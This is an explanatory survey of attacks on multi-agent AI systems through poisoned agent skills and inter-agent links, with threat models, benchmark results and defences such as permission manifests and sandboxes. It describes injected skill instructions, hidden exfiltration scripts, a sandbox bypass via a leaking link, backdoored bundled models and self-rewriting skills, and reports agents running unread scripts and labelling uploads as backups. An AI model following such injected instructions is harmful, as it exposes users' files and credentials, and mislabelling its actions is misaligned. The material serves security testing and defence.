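# Skill-based and topology-based attacks on multi-agent AI systems, and how to test for them

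## Agents, skills and the links between agents

An agent is a language model that plans, calls tools and acts on a task with some independence. A multi-agent AI system is a group of agents that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages, results or files while they work. Businesses have begun to use these systems for software engineering, finance and customer records. One agent may gather information, another may plan, and a third may be able to move money or change files.

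Attackers can exploit both the skills that agents load and the links between agents. Skills are packages of instructions, often from strangers. In a skill-based attack, the attacker writes or alters a skill so that an agent that loads it does what the attacker wants. Agents also act on what other agents send them. A system's topology is the graph of who can send messages or tasks to whom. A topology-based attack uses these links to carry text from an agent that the attacker can reach to one that the attacker cannot reach directly.

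### The parts of a multi-agent system

*MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing multi-agent systems by attacking them, uses the usual formal description of such a system, M = (A, E, T). A is the set of agents, a₁ to aₙ, and E is the set of communication edges between them. T contains a set of tools for each agent, T₁ to Tₙ. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending a message. Each agent also has a role and a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

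The system description needs a fourth element to account for skills. If Sᵢ is the set of skills that agent aᵢ can load, and S collects those sets, the description becomes M = (A, E, T, S). Two agents with the same model, tools and neighbours can behave quite differently once one of them has loaded a skill. Someone who can add a package to Sᵢ can therefore alter the system's behaviour without changing A, E or T.

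Edges have a direction. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, records them in a matrix of zeros and ones, where a one means that agent i sees the output of agent j. In practice, messages tend to go both ways, since a manager hands out a subtask and the worker sends back a result. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counts both as edges, which is the right choice for security because the result can carry hostile text just as well as the subtask can.

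In running software, an edge may simply be a tool call. In one set-up in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), every agent's system prompt lists the other agents. To get help, an agent names one of them and writes an instruction, which the surrounding software converts into a call to that agent. Other systems fix the edges in code. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, gives the example of LangGraph, a framework in which developers write out the permitted transitions and can put approval steps between them. Both kinds of system may look the same in a diagram, but forbidding a link only in a prompt is a weaker barrier than blocking it in software.

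### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex.

The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a directory with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what it does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The body below the header is free-form text, such as steps to follow, examples and edge cases. The directory may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or data files. For example, the body of a skill for handling PDF files might contain an instruction to run a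 bundled script whenever a user wants to extract text from a document.

An agent does not take all of this in at once. The context window, the stretch of text that a model can work with at one time, is limited, so the software that runs the agent loads skills in stages:

1. At startup it puts the name and description of every installed skill into the agent's context, at a cost of roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one).
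2. When a request arrives, the agent judges which descriptions fit it and loads the full body of the skill it chooses. The specification recommends keeping a body under 5,000 tokens.
3. While following the body, the agent opens other files or runs scripts as the instructions call for them.

Fifty installed skills take up about 5,000 tokens at startup, whereas loading their full bodies would take up 250,000 if each were at the recommended limit.

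Li and colleagues write the choice in the second stage as a function r(q, mᵢ), which equals 1 if the skill with name and description mᵢ is relevant to request q and 0 if it isn't. The language model itself judges relevance from a description that the skill's author wrote, and the format includes no check that the skill's body matches that description. In the third stage, when an agent runs a bundled script, only the script's output enters the agent's context, not its source code.

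One optional header field, allowed-tools, names tools that the skill may use, but it is not a dependable permission system. The specification marks the field as experimental, and Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies it when authorising tool use while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it. The same package can therefore run with different tool permissions in different products. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) point out in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that agents typically treat every line of a skill's body as an instruction. This makes a poisoned skill file convenient for an attacker.

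### Tools, skills and advertised skills

A tool has a fixed interface. Under the Model Context Protocol, a 2024 standard for connecting AI applications to outside software, a server declares each tool and the parameters it accepts, and the model fills in their values. A file-deletion tool might accept only a path. A skill gives the agent instructions rather than parameters to fill in. For example, the instructions could be to look for duplicates, check a retention list and then call the deletion tool on whatever remains. The distinction is less clear when a skill includes its own script, because the script gives the agent something new to run.

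The word "skill" also has a second, unrelated use. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different developers delegate work to each other. An agent that uses it publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, address, security requirements and "skills". Each skill entry has an identifier, a name, a description, some keywords and sometimes a few sample requests. Google Cloud's technical reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", and the A2A project's tutorial, *Agent Skills & Agent Card*, says it tells clients what kinds of tasks an agent is good for. These entries are listings, and agents do not load them as instructions.

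Listings still affect where work goes. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, notes that a routing agent reads them when deciding whether to send an agent any work. Under the protocol, the sender also can't see the receiving agent's tools, memory, model or plans. It has little besides the listing to go on, so a false advertisement can draw tasks towards an attacker's agent. An advertised skill thus changes which edges the work travels along, unlike a skill package, which changes what happens inside one agent.

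### Five shapes of network

Researchers mostly test five topologies.

- In a chain, agents work in a fixed order and each receives the output of the one before. MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate the departments of a software company, are the standard examples, and both *ST-EVO* (2026), a paper on generating topologies automatically, and the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* class them this way.
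- In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which have no direct contact. The centre is usually an orchestrator, the agent that splits a request into subtasks and assigns them. The survey puts OpenAI's Swarm here.
- A tree has several levels. The agent at the top delegates to coordinators, who delegate to specialists. Xu and colleagues built their test systems for finance, software engineering and customer management as trees with three layers.
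- A ring is a chain whose last agent passes its output back to the first. The clearest example is a research method rather than a product: in the Relay scheme of *Exchange-of-Thought* (2023), which has language models share their reasoning, every model receives the previous output of its predecessor.
- In a mesh, agents communicate with many or all of their peers and no centre controls the traffic. The survey's example is TradingAgents, where agents with roles such as risk manager and technical trader debate investment decisions.

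Different papers can give the same framework different labels. *ST-EVO* classes AutoGen, a framework from 2023, as a star, the survey classes it as a star or a mesh, and Liang and colleagues class it as a tree. All three can be right, because AutoGen lets developers connect agents however they like. Liang and colleagues also built all five shapes in each of three frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL). A tester can therefore infer little about the graph of a particular deployment from the name of its framework.

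"Mesh" means different things in different papers. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how bias spreads between agents, distinguishes a fully connected network of five agents, in which each hears the other four, from a mesh, in which each hears only three. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, any agent in a mesh can delegate to any other. A result about mesh networks in one paper may therefore not apply to mesh networks in the other.

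Topologies differ in how many messages their agents receive. *Exchange-of-Thought* counts the messages that n models receive in a round, including each model's own earlier output. The total is 2n for a ring, 3n − 2 for a star, 7(n − 1)/2 for a binary tree and n² for a fully connected network, which for seven models gives 14, 19, 21 and 49. Topologies also differ in the number of hops between agents, where a hop is one transfer of content from one agent to the next. With seven agents, text needs six hops to get from one end of a chain to the other, two to get between outer agents of a star, and one to get between any two agents in a fully connected network. Neither figure measures danger by itself. A short route gives hostile text fewer chances to get lost, but a well-connected agent also receives more messages from honest agents.

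The graph also doesn't show who makes the final decision. In *Corrupting Ties*, agents in the mesh and the fully connected network decide by majority vote, while in the star, the chain and the ring one designated agent decides. Single deciders are common even where agents argue as equals. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 151 debate designs, found that 38.4% use a judge. Corrupting the judge is very different from corrupting one of five voters, although each counts as one corrupted agent.

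### An example with four agents

Liang and colleagues illustrate their work with four roles in LangManus, which they describe as roughly a chain. The Browser reads the web, the Supervisor receives the Browser's report, the Planner decides the next step, and the FileManager can delete files.

Suppose a user asks this system to find out which of a supplier's price lists are out of date and delete the office copies. The Supervisor receives the request and sends the Browser to the supplier's website. The Browser finds a notice that the supplier has withdrawn the 2023 and 2024 lists and reports this to the Supervisor. This report is the first hop for content from the page. The second hop occurs when the Supervisor forwards the report and the user's request to the Planner. The Planner concludes that the office copies of those two lists should be deleted and instructs the FileManager to do so, which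 is the third hop.

The FileManager might also have a skill for tidying folders. The skill's name and description have been in the FileManager's context since startup. The deletion task matches the description, so the FileManager loads the skill's body and follows its instruction to run a script that looks for other documents linking to the files. The script's output lists none. The FileManager deletes both price lists and reports to the agent above it.

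In this system the Browser is the entry agent, where outside content first comes in. The FileManager is the privileged agent, meaning one that can take consequential actions. It never saw the website and received only an instruction from the Planner, its normal source of instructions. The website was supposed to affect which files were deleted, because that was the purpose of the request. If an operator blocked all web information from reaching the FileManager, the system would be safe but unable to do this job. The difficult part is letting the agents use facts from the page without following instructions in it.

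### Prompt injection and how testers count it

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were a legitimate instruction. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's own input, from indirect injection, which the agent picks up from web pages, documents, support tickets or tool outputs while it works.

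The weakness arises because a skill's instructions and the material it works on reach the model as natural-language text, with no separation between them, and the model processes both in the same way. Li and colleagues compare this with database queries, where programmers solved a similar problem by sending the query and the user's values through separate channels, so that the database never runs a value as a command.

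Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. This number depends heavily on how the testers define success. Liang and colleagues use two definitions. For an exposed agent such as the Browser, an attack succeeds if the agent passes the attacker's instruction on to the next agent. For the whole system, it succeeds only if the system correctly carries out the instruction. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, running in Magentic-One, harmful instructions got past the exposed agent in 60% to 68% of attempts, and the system executed them in 42% to 54%, depending on the topology. Quoting only the higher range would overstate how often real damage followed.

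Retries also affect the success rate. The method of Xu and colleagues analyzes each failed attack, revises it and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of rounds. If a single try worked 20% of the time and tries were independent, at least one of five tries would work in about 67% of cases. A rate measured with retries is therefore a different quantity from a rate measured on single attempts, even when both are reported as "attack success rate".

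Testers also need to measure the benign success rate, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes correctly. A FileManager that refuses every deletion would score perfectly on attack tests but fail the legitimate task of deleting the old price lists.

### Fixing the threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker can do and is trying to achieve. For multi-agent systems, it consists mostly of where the attacker enters, what the attacker knows, how many agents are compromised, and what counts as success. Three of the papers above differ considerably on these points.

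| | Liang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Web pages or documents that an exposed agent reads | Agents inside the system, through injected text, altered tools or an altered environment | A skill that the attacker publishes or alters, or content that the skill fetches |
| Knowledge | Nothing about the agents or topology at first; can submit queries and read final answers | Roles, topology and all messages, but not the models' parameters | The skill's contents; no privileged access to the user's machine beyond what the skill obtains |
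| Compromised agents | None at the start | At most k, never the one that holds the target tool | No fixed number; any agent that loads the skill |
| Success | The system executes the injected instruction | The system executes a chosen restricted tool for the malicious goal | Running code, taking data, altering later sessions or redirecting the agent's actions |

The compromise budget, k, is the number of agents that the attacker is assumed to control or influence directly. Agents that only pass the attacker's text along do not count. In the four-agent example, an attacker who corrupts the Browser has a budget of one, even if the Supervisor and the Planner then forward the text in full.

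The papers' assumptions about the attacker deserve as much scrutiny as their results. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' model can read all the traffic between agents, which fits an insider or someone who has already broken in. Liang and colleagues start with a much weaker attacker, who can still question the system and study its answers. That access is realistic for a public service but less so for a company's internal agents. If the two attacks had similar success rates, the one that works for the weaker attacker would be more worrying, other things being equal.

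In the price-list example, a tester might assume that the attacker is an outsider who can edit the supplier's page but knows nothing about the agents behind the Browser and controls none of them. The attack could then count as successful if the FileManager deletes a file the user wanted to keep. If the tester instead counted a bad plan from the Planner as success, the attack would count even if the FileManager refused to carry out the plan.

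## How a skill gives an attacker control of an agent

In the price-list example, an attacker who edits the supplier's website needs three hops to get an instruction to the FileManager, the agent that can delete files. Writing the FileManager's folder-tidying skill avoids those hops, because the FileManager reads the skill directly and treats it as instructions to follow.

### Why skills are harder to defend against than web pages

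Most defences against prompt injection assume that a system can tell instructions from data. Some put markers around outside text so that the model treats it only as material to work on. Others train the model to ignore instructions in tool outputs, or run a detector that looks for instructions where none belong. These defences make sense for an email that the agent should summarise, because any order in it, such as one to forward the whole inbox, is suspicious. A skill file, however, consists entirely of instructions, so a detector that looks for instructions would have to flag every skill. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that the question for a skill is whether any of its instructions are bad.

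A stricter defence works out the permitted actions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. A web page can then supply facts but can't add steps. This doesn't suit skills either, because people install them so that the agent will take steps the user never spelled out.

Skills also have more authority than web pages. Li and colleagues explain that the software treats a skill's text as an extension of the system prompt. The text therefore has much the same authority as the developer's instructions, and nothing marks it as untrusted. Any script in the package runs with the agent's permissions, which on a developer's computer can include access to the user's files, saved passwords and network connection.

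When users install a skill, they approve roughly what its description declares. Li and colleagues call this set of actions Dᵢ and the set of everything the agent can do 𝒜. The format doesn't confine the skill to Dᵢ, so in practice a user who approves Dᵢ grants the skill all of 𝒜. The approval also covers later sessions and later versions of the skill, including a version that an attacker has since altered.

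In October 2025 Schmotz and colleagues showed that a user's approval of one action can also let an attacker's script run. They added a step to a presentation-editing skill published by Anthropic, so that a "backup" script ran after each edit and uploaded the presentation to an outside server. While editing a slide, Claude Code asked for permission to run Python commands, and the testers chose the "don't ask again" option. That approval usually covered the added script, so the upload went ahead without another permission request. The agent's closing summary described the upload as a backup. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but Schmotz and colleagues gave no success rate.

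### Where the harm can sit

The harmful part of a skill can be in any of five places, which take effect at different stages of loading.

| Place | When it takes effect | What the agent's model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Description | At startup, before any request | The text, as part of the system prompt |
| Main instructions | When the agent selects the skill | The full text |
| Bundled script | When the agent runs it | Only the output, unless the agent opens the file |
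| Content fetched at run time | When the instructions or a script fetch it | The text if the agent reads it; only the output if a script handles it |
| Bundled model weights | When the skill's code calls the model | Only the result |

An attacker who controls a skill's description can influence whether the agent picks the skill and prepare the agent to accept what comes later. Skill-Inject (Schmotz et al.) compared attackers who controlled a passage in the body with attackers who also controlled one sentence of the description. Averaged over GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-mini, agents carried out the injected action 38.7% of the time when the attacker controlled only the body passage and 52.8% of the time when the attacker controlled both. The 2025 demonstration found no difference between the description and the body, but it used one skill and one product, so the later result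 deserves more weight.

Some injections in the main instructions failed at one line of the file but worked at another. Changing the user's task made no statistically significant difference to whether injections worked. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess exactly what a user will ask for, as long as the task calls for the skill.

Scripts work better for the attacker than text does. Skill-Inject distinguishes obvious injections, which no agent should carry out, from contextual ones, which would be legitimate in some settings. Moving the harmful part from the skill's text into a script raised the success rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious injections and from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that models have learned to recognise harmful code in text they read but tend to trust a script as part of the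 skill.

A skill can also direct the agent to fetch a web page, or include a script that downloads more code. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker may control that page or code. Such an attacker can change the harmful content after the user has installed the skill, without changing the installed package.

The hardest part of a skill to inspect is a machine-learning model inside the package. In *BADSKILL*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as a hidden switch in a skill. The skill turns each request into a list of parameters, x, and the bundled model gives it a score p(x) between 0 and 1. The skill runs the attacker's code if p(x) is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise does its advertised job. They trained the model to give high scores only when several ordinary-looking parameters occur together. This rule exists only in the model's weights, so a reviewer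 can't tell from the code which requests will trigger the attack.

Tie and colleagues tested eight models with 494 million to 7.1 billion parameters, using 396 requests that should trigger the hidden code and 571 that shouldn't. Averaged over eight skills, the code ran for 97.5% to 99.5% of the triggering requests, depending on the model. Accuracy on the other requests fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Even heavy typing errors in the requests only lowered the attack's success rate on the smallest model from 98.9% to 80.7%.

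Tie and colleagues ran these tests in a simulated environment and tested no defences, and the hidden code only wrote a harmless marker file. Their rates measure how reliably the attacker's own switch works, whereas most tests in this field measure whether the agent's model goes along with something harmful. The agent has no chance to refuse here, because it sees only the result the skill returns.

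### What Skill-Inject found

Skill-Inject contains 23 skills for work such as document processing, machine learning, payments and healthcare. Schmotz and colleagues wrote 30 obvious and 41 contextual injections for these skills and paired the injections with realistic user tasks. This gave 202 injection-task pairs, 76 obvious and 126 contextual. The obvious injections include instructions to wipe the file system, encrypt the user's documents for ransom and send phishing emails to all the user's contacts.

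The benchmark varies the attacker's strength. The weakest attacker can only insert text into the skill's body. A stronger one can also add one script to the package, and another can insert text into the body and control one sentence of the description.

The tests covered twelve models, each running in its maker's own coding agent:

- GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-4 and the Mini and Max versions of GPT-5.1-Codex in OpenAI's Codex
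- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro in Gemini CLI

With the injected text in the body of the skill file and no special security instructions, the agents carried out between 41.0% (Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the contextual injections. Most models carried out more than half. Rates varied more between models for the obvious injections. The table gives the rate for single runs and the share of injections that worked in at least one of five positions in the file.

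| Model | Single run | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns come from different sets of injections and different judges, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. For most models, though, they show fairly clearly that an attacker with a few tries does better than the single-run rate suggests. Model size is a poor predictor of safety. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, resisted best, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, also a small model, resisted worst.

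### Instructions that are harmful only in some settings

Suppose a skill for editing presentations includes an instruction to send a copy of every changed file to a certain server. An agent should follow this instruction if its company runs the server for backups, but doing so would leak documents if the server belongs to a stranger. The skill's text is the same in both cases, so reading it is not enough to determine whether the instruction is safe to follow.

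Skill-Inject handles this by adding a security policy to the system prompt. For each contextual injection there is one policy that authorises the action and another that forbids it. A perfect agent would carry out the action 100% of the time under the authorising policy and 0% of the time under the forbidding one. The averages for GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-mini were nowhere near this:

| Policy in the system prompt | Injection in the body only | Injection in the body and description |
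|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% | 50.1% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |

When the injection was only in the skill's body, the agents took an action about a quarter of the time if the policy forbade it and less than half of the time if the policy authorised it, a difference of 17.0 points. When the attacker also controlled a sentence in the skill's description, the difference shrank to 6.4 points, so the policy had little influence on whether the agents acted.

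The 41% to 79% range comes from runs with no policy, where following the instruction may have been reasonable. Runs in which a policy forbade following it are better evidence of a security failure.

Screening skills before use involves the same trade-off. Schmotz and colleagues asked language models to judge whether skills were safe. The judges approved between 88% and 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of those with injections. However, all except the Gemini models and GPT-5.1-mini kept rejecting skills with contextual injections even when the policy authorised the action. A company that relied on such a judge would block some of its own legitimate procedures.

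### Attackers who revise their skills

The injections in Skill-Inject are handwritten, and a determined attacker could improve on them. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) automates the process with three agents. The first writes a poisoned skill whose harmful part is in a script. The second, the victim, carries out a task with the skill installed. The third, an evaluator, reads the record of what the victim did. If the attack failed, the evaluator reports why, and the first agent revises the skill's instructions but leaves the script unchanged.

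Jia and colleagues compared this with handwritten attacks by taking skills and scripts from Skill-Inject and replacing only the instructions around them. The average success rate across four models in Claude Code rose from 32.3% to 69.1%. The scripts were identical, so the difference came from how well the instructions fitted the script into the skill's normal work.

Another test used 100 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for an agent called OpenClaw. Again in Claude Code, the method succeeded in 97.2% of cases with GLM-4.7, 94.7% with MiniMax-M2.1, 83.8% with GPT-5-mini and 47.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a smaller test on 30 skills with newer models, the success rate was above 90% for each of DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7, and 74.3% for MiMo-V2.7, but 28.7% for GPT-5.4 and 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

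"Success" here means only that the agent ran the hidden script. Any damage would depend on the agent's permissions and network access. The comparison with a naive attack, which scored 0% on every model, is also weaker than it looks. The naive attack puts commands directly into the skill's text and has no hidden script, so on a literal reading of the definition it could hardly have scored above 0%.

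A real attacker usually can't practise on the victim's agent before publishing a skill. Jia and colleagues therefore also tested skills tuned against GLM-4.7 on other models, without changing them. The rates dropped to 79.8% for MiniMax-M2.1, 49.8% for GPT-5-mini and 35.8% for Sonnet 4.6. These lower rates are probably closer to what an outsider could achieve.

Other tests suggest that attackers may not need to tune their skills much. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had six language models turn 471 real shell commands into 2,826 harmless-looking skills, which were not revised based on how a victim agent responded. Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command in about 96% of runs, and Qwen Code did so in 72% to 74%. Agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99% of all runs. Most other failed attacks did not work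 because the agent overlooked the harmful step or mentioned it without committing to run it.

### Harm now and harm later

A user may keep a skill for months, but most tests stop after one task. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 879 attacks on 71 skills that also covers later use. In *fixed-payload poisoning* (687 attacks), the harmful content is in the package from the start and takes effect during whichever task reaches it. In *self-mutating poisoning* (192 attacks), the first task looks harmless but rewrites part of the installed skill, and the damage occurs when a later task uses the rewritten skill.

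Ning and colleagues also sort the attacks by the part of the agent's work that they harm:

- Attacks on the data pipeline steal data, falsify the user's results or contaminate trusted data.
- Attacks on the system environment change files, weaken access controls, install malware or leave a backdoor.
- Attacks on the agent's autonomy divert it to another goal, make it erase evidence or use its authority to send the attacker's content to other people.

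A program checks whether each attack worked by looking for a specific end state, such as a changed file. This is firmer evidence than a language model's opinion. The table gives the success rates for both kinds of poisoning, followed by the share of fixed-payload runs in which the agent noticed something suspicious and refused.

| Agent and model | Fixed payload | Self-mutating | Refusals, fixed payload |
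|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 69.3% | 2.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 65.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 45.8% | 0.6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 51.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 51.6% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 42.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 32.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 9.4% | 37.8% |

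Attacks sometimes fail because the agent never opened the poisoned file, rather than because it resisted. Self-mutating attacks succeeded in 9.4% of runs against Opus 4.7, but in 41.5% of the runs in which it engaged with the file. An agent that became better at using its skills could therefore become easier to attack.

Splitting the attack over two sessions also makes refusals rarer, probably because neither session looks very alarming on its own. Sonnet 4.6 refused in 25.3% of fixed-payload runs but only 2.1% of self-mutating ones, and Kimi K2.6's refusal rate fell from 20.0% to zero. The self-mutating tests were narrow, though, covering only twelve pairs of tasks and one method of rewriting the skill.

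Users may not notice anything wrong. When a fixed-payload attack succeeded, the user's own task also succeeded 48.1% of the time on average. Poisoned skills made little difference to how many tasks most agents completed. The main exception was Opus 4.7, whose task success fell from 61.4% to 47.6%, probably because it sometimes rejected the useful parts of a skill along with the harmful ones.

Attack success rates for GPT-5.4 vary widely with the set-up. Jia and colleagues got it to run a hidden script 28.7% of the time in Claude Code, while Ning and colleagues produced a completed harmful outcome 86.3% of the time in Codex. The second rate is three times as high, even though it uses a stricter measure of success. The two studies also used different attacks and tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. An attack success rate for a model is therefore of little use unless it is reported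 with the agent software and the attack.

### Attacking through an unmodified skill

A non-malicious skill can also be dangerous if it does something sensitive with whatever input it receives. *SkillAttack* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can write requests to the agent but can't change the skill, the system prompt or the software. In a multi-agent system, another agent might send those requests.

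Their method first has a language model audit the skill for inputs an attacker could control, sensitive operations those inputs could reach, and the conditions under which this would happen. For each weakness, the method works out a path from the request, through the skill's instructions, to the sensitive operation and the harm. It then writes a request meant to lead the agent along that path. If the agent refuses or does something else, the method finds where the agent left the path and revises the request. The method tests up to five weaknesses per skill, with up to five rounds for each, so the attacker may make as many as 25 attempts per skill.

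Duan and colleagues ran this in OpenClaw on the 71 injections from Skill-Inject and on the 100 most popular skills from ClawHub. They counted a skill as exploited if at least one attempt led the agent to carry out a harmful operation or try to.

| Model | Obvious injections | Contextual injections | Popular ClawHub skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 77% | 68% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 71% | 23% |
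| Hunyuan 2.0 Instruct | 90% | 88% | 23% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 90% | 71% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 87% | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 85% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83% | 76% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 73% | 56% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 64% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 78% | 9% |

Only the last column covers ordinary skills. The skills in the other two already contained malicious instructions before the search began, so the high rates there don't show that ordinary skills are easy to exploit. The rate for the popular skills in the last column averages about 16% across the ten models, which is much lower but still serious for software that many people have installed. A single attempt that openly asked for something harmful worked on at most 4% of the same skills.

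Only about 24% of the successful attacks worked in the first two rounds, while 65% first worked in the third or fourth. A tester who tried each skill once or twice would have missed most of the successful attacks.

### Permissions, sandboxes and written policies

The simplest defence is to tell the agent what it may not do. In the Skill-Inject results above, a policy forbidding the specific action lowered the average rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, but someone has to foresee the action to write such a policy. Ning and colleagues took a subset of attacks that had worked especially well and tried a general warning that skills may contain malicious content. The warning helped some agents, but the rate stayed above 70% for nearly all of them. They also found that existing skill scanners missed a substantial share of the poisoned skills.

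Software enforces permissions, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea from Android phones, where each app has to declare what it needs. Every skill comes with a manifest that lists its permissions, for example to read files or send data over the network. When the agent tries to act, SkillGuard translates the action into the permission it requires and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. By default, it blocks anything without explicit authorisation. For shell commands, a small separate agent works out which permissions the command and its scripts would need.

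In tests with Skill-Inject attacks on three coding agents, SkillGuard reduced the success rate of contextual injections from 35.3% to 20.7% and of obvious injections from 36.7% to 18.0%. It increased token use by 24.7% on average. Task completion was maintained in Gemini CLI and Claude Code and fell slightly in Codex CLI. Roughly half of the attacks that worked without SkillGuard still worked with it, which Pan and colleagues partly attribute to overly broad permissions. For example, a skill that legitimately needs network access may be able to send a file to the wrong place unless the permission also lists the allowed destinations.

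The right permissions also depend on what the user has asked for. A skill that reports on a code repository might properly send its report to a colleague when the user asks for that, but not when the user only wants a summary on screen. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, build this into their definition. An action a is over-privileged under a request p if it is a sensitive type of action and either p doesn't authorise it or the task would succeed without it:

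OverPriv(a, p) = Sensitive(a) ∧ (¬Authorised(a, p) ∨ Unnecessary(a, p))

SkillScope maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, generates user requests that the skill could serve, and replays each one with the suspicious action removed. If the task still succeeds, the action was unnecessary. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action happens only when a request calls for it. This cut the number of over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in the test still succeeded. The figure isn't comparable with SkillGuard's because it counts excessive actions by skills in general, many of them caused by careless design, rather than successful deliberate attacks. SkillScope doesn't cover harmful behaviour that appears neither in the skill's files nor during replay.

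A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, regardless of the skill's instructions. There is little evidence on how well this works for skills. When Schmotz and colleagues tried their presentation attack in Claude's web interface in 2025, the sandbox blocked the upload because it allowed network traffic only to package managers. They then changed the attack so that the agent's answer to the user included a link containing a password from the presentation. The sandbox did not prevent this, and the password would leak if the user opened the link.

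Sandboxing varies between products too. Li and colleagues report that the same skill runs in a sandbox on the Claude API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. A skill that needs the network can't work in a sandbox that blocks network access. Because skills don't have to declare everything they need, an operator can't easily tell how restrictive the sandbox should be.

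In a multi-agent system, limiting one agent may not be enough. If a skill can't delete files itself, it might get its agent to ask the FileManager to delete them. By design, SkillGuard requires permission to delegate to another agent, which would address this in principle. But Pan and colleagues measured its effect on attacks against individual coding agents, so their figures don't show how well it would work when the harmful request comes from another agent.

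## How harmful skills reach agents

Most of the experiments above began with a poisoned skill already installed, but in practice an attacker first has to get it there. One way is to publish it in a public registry, a website where people find skills written by strangers. The other is to get the agent to write it. Some agents write new skills from records of their past work, and an attacker may be able to plant or select those records.

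### Publishing on a registry

Li and colleagues report that the major skill marketplaces require no security review. By contrast, ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier kind of extension that OpenAI shut down in April 2024, had to pass automated and human checks before they appeared in the plugin store. The registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com mainly list skills they find in public GitHub repositories, so an attacker can get a skill listed by putting it in a public repository of their own.

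An attacker can copy a useful skill instead of writing one. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-exact clone of a legitimate presentation skill. Someone had added three lines to a 484-line file, and these made the agent run a script that uploaded the user's files. The addition closely resembles the "backup" script in the 2025 demonstration by Schmotz and colleagues, so it may have been copied from published research.

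Yang and colleagues list three channels through which companies get skills: public marketplaces, open-source repositories that developers copy to start a project, and employees who pass skill files from one internal repository to another. Skills from these channels rarely go through the code review that a company applies to its own software libraries. Blocking public registries would close only one of these channels, and a harmful skill that has already got in can spread between internal repositories.

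### Copied names and false prerequisites

The largest early campaign took place on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw agents. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills there in early 2026 and reported that 341 were malicious, 335 of them from a single campaign it named ClawHavoc (*clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026).

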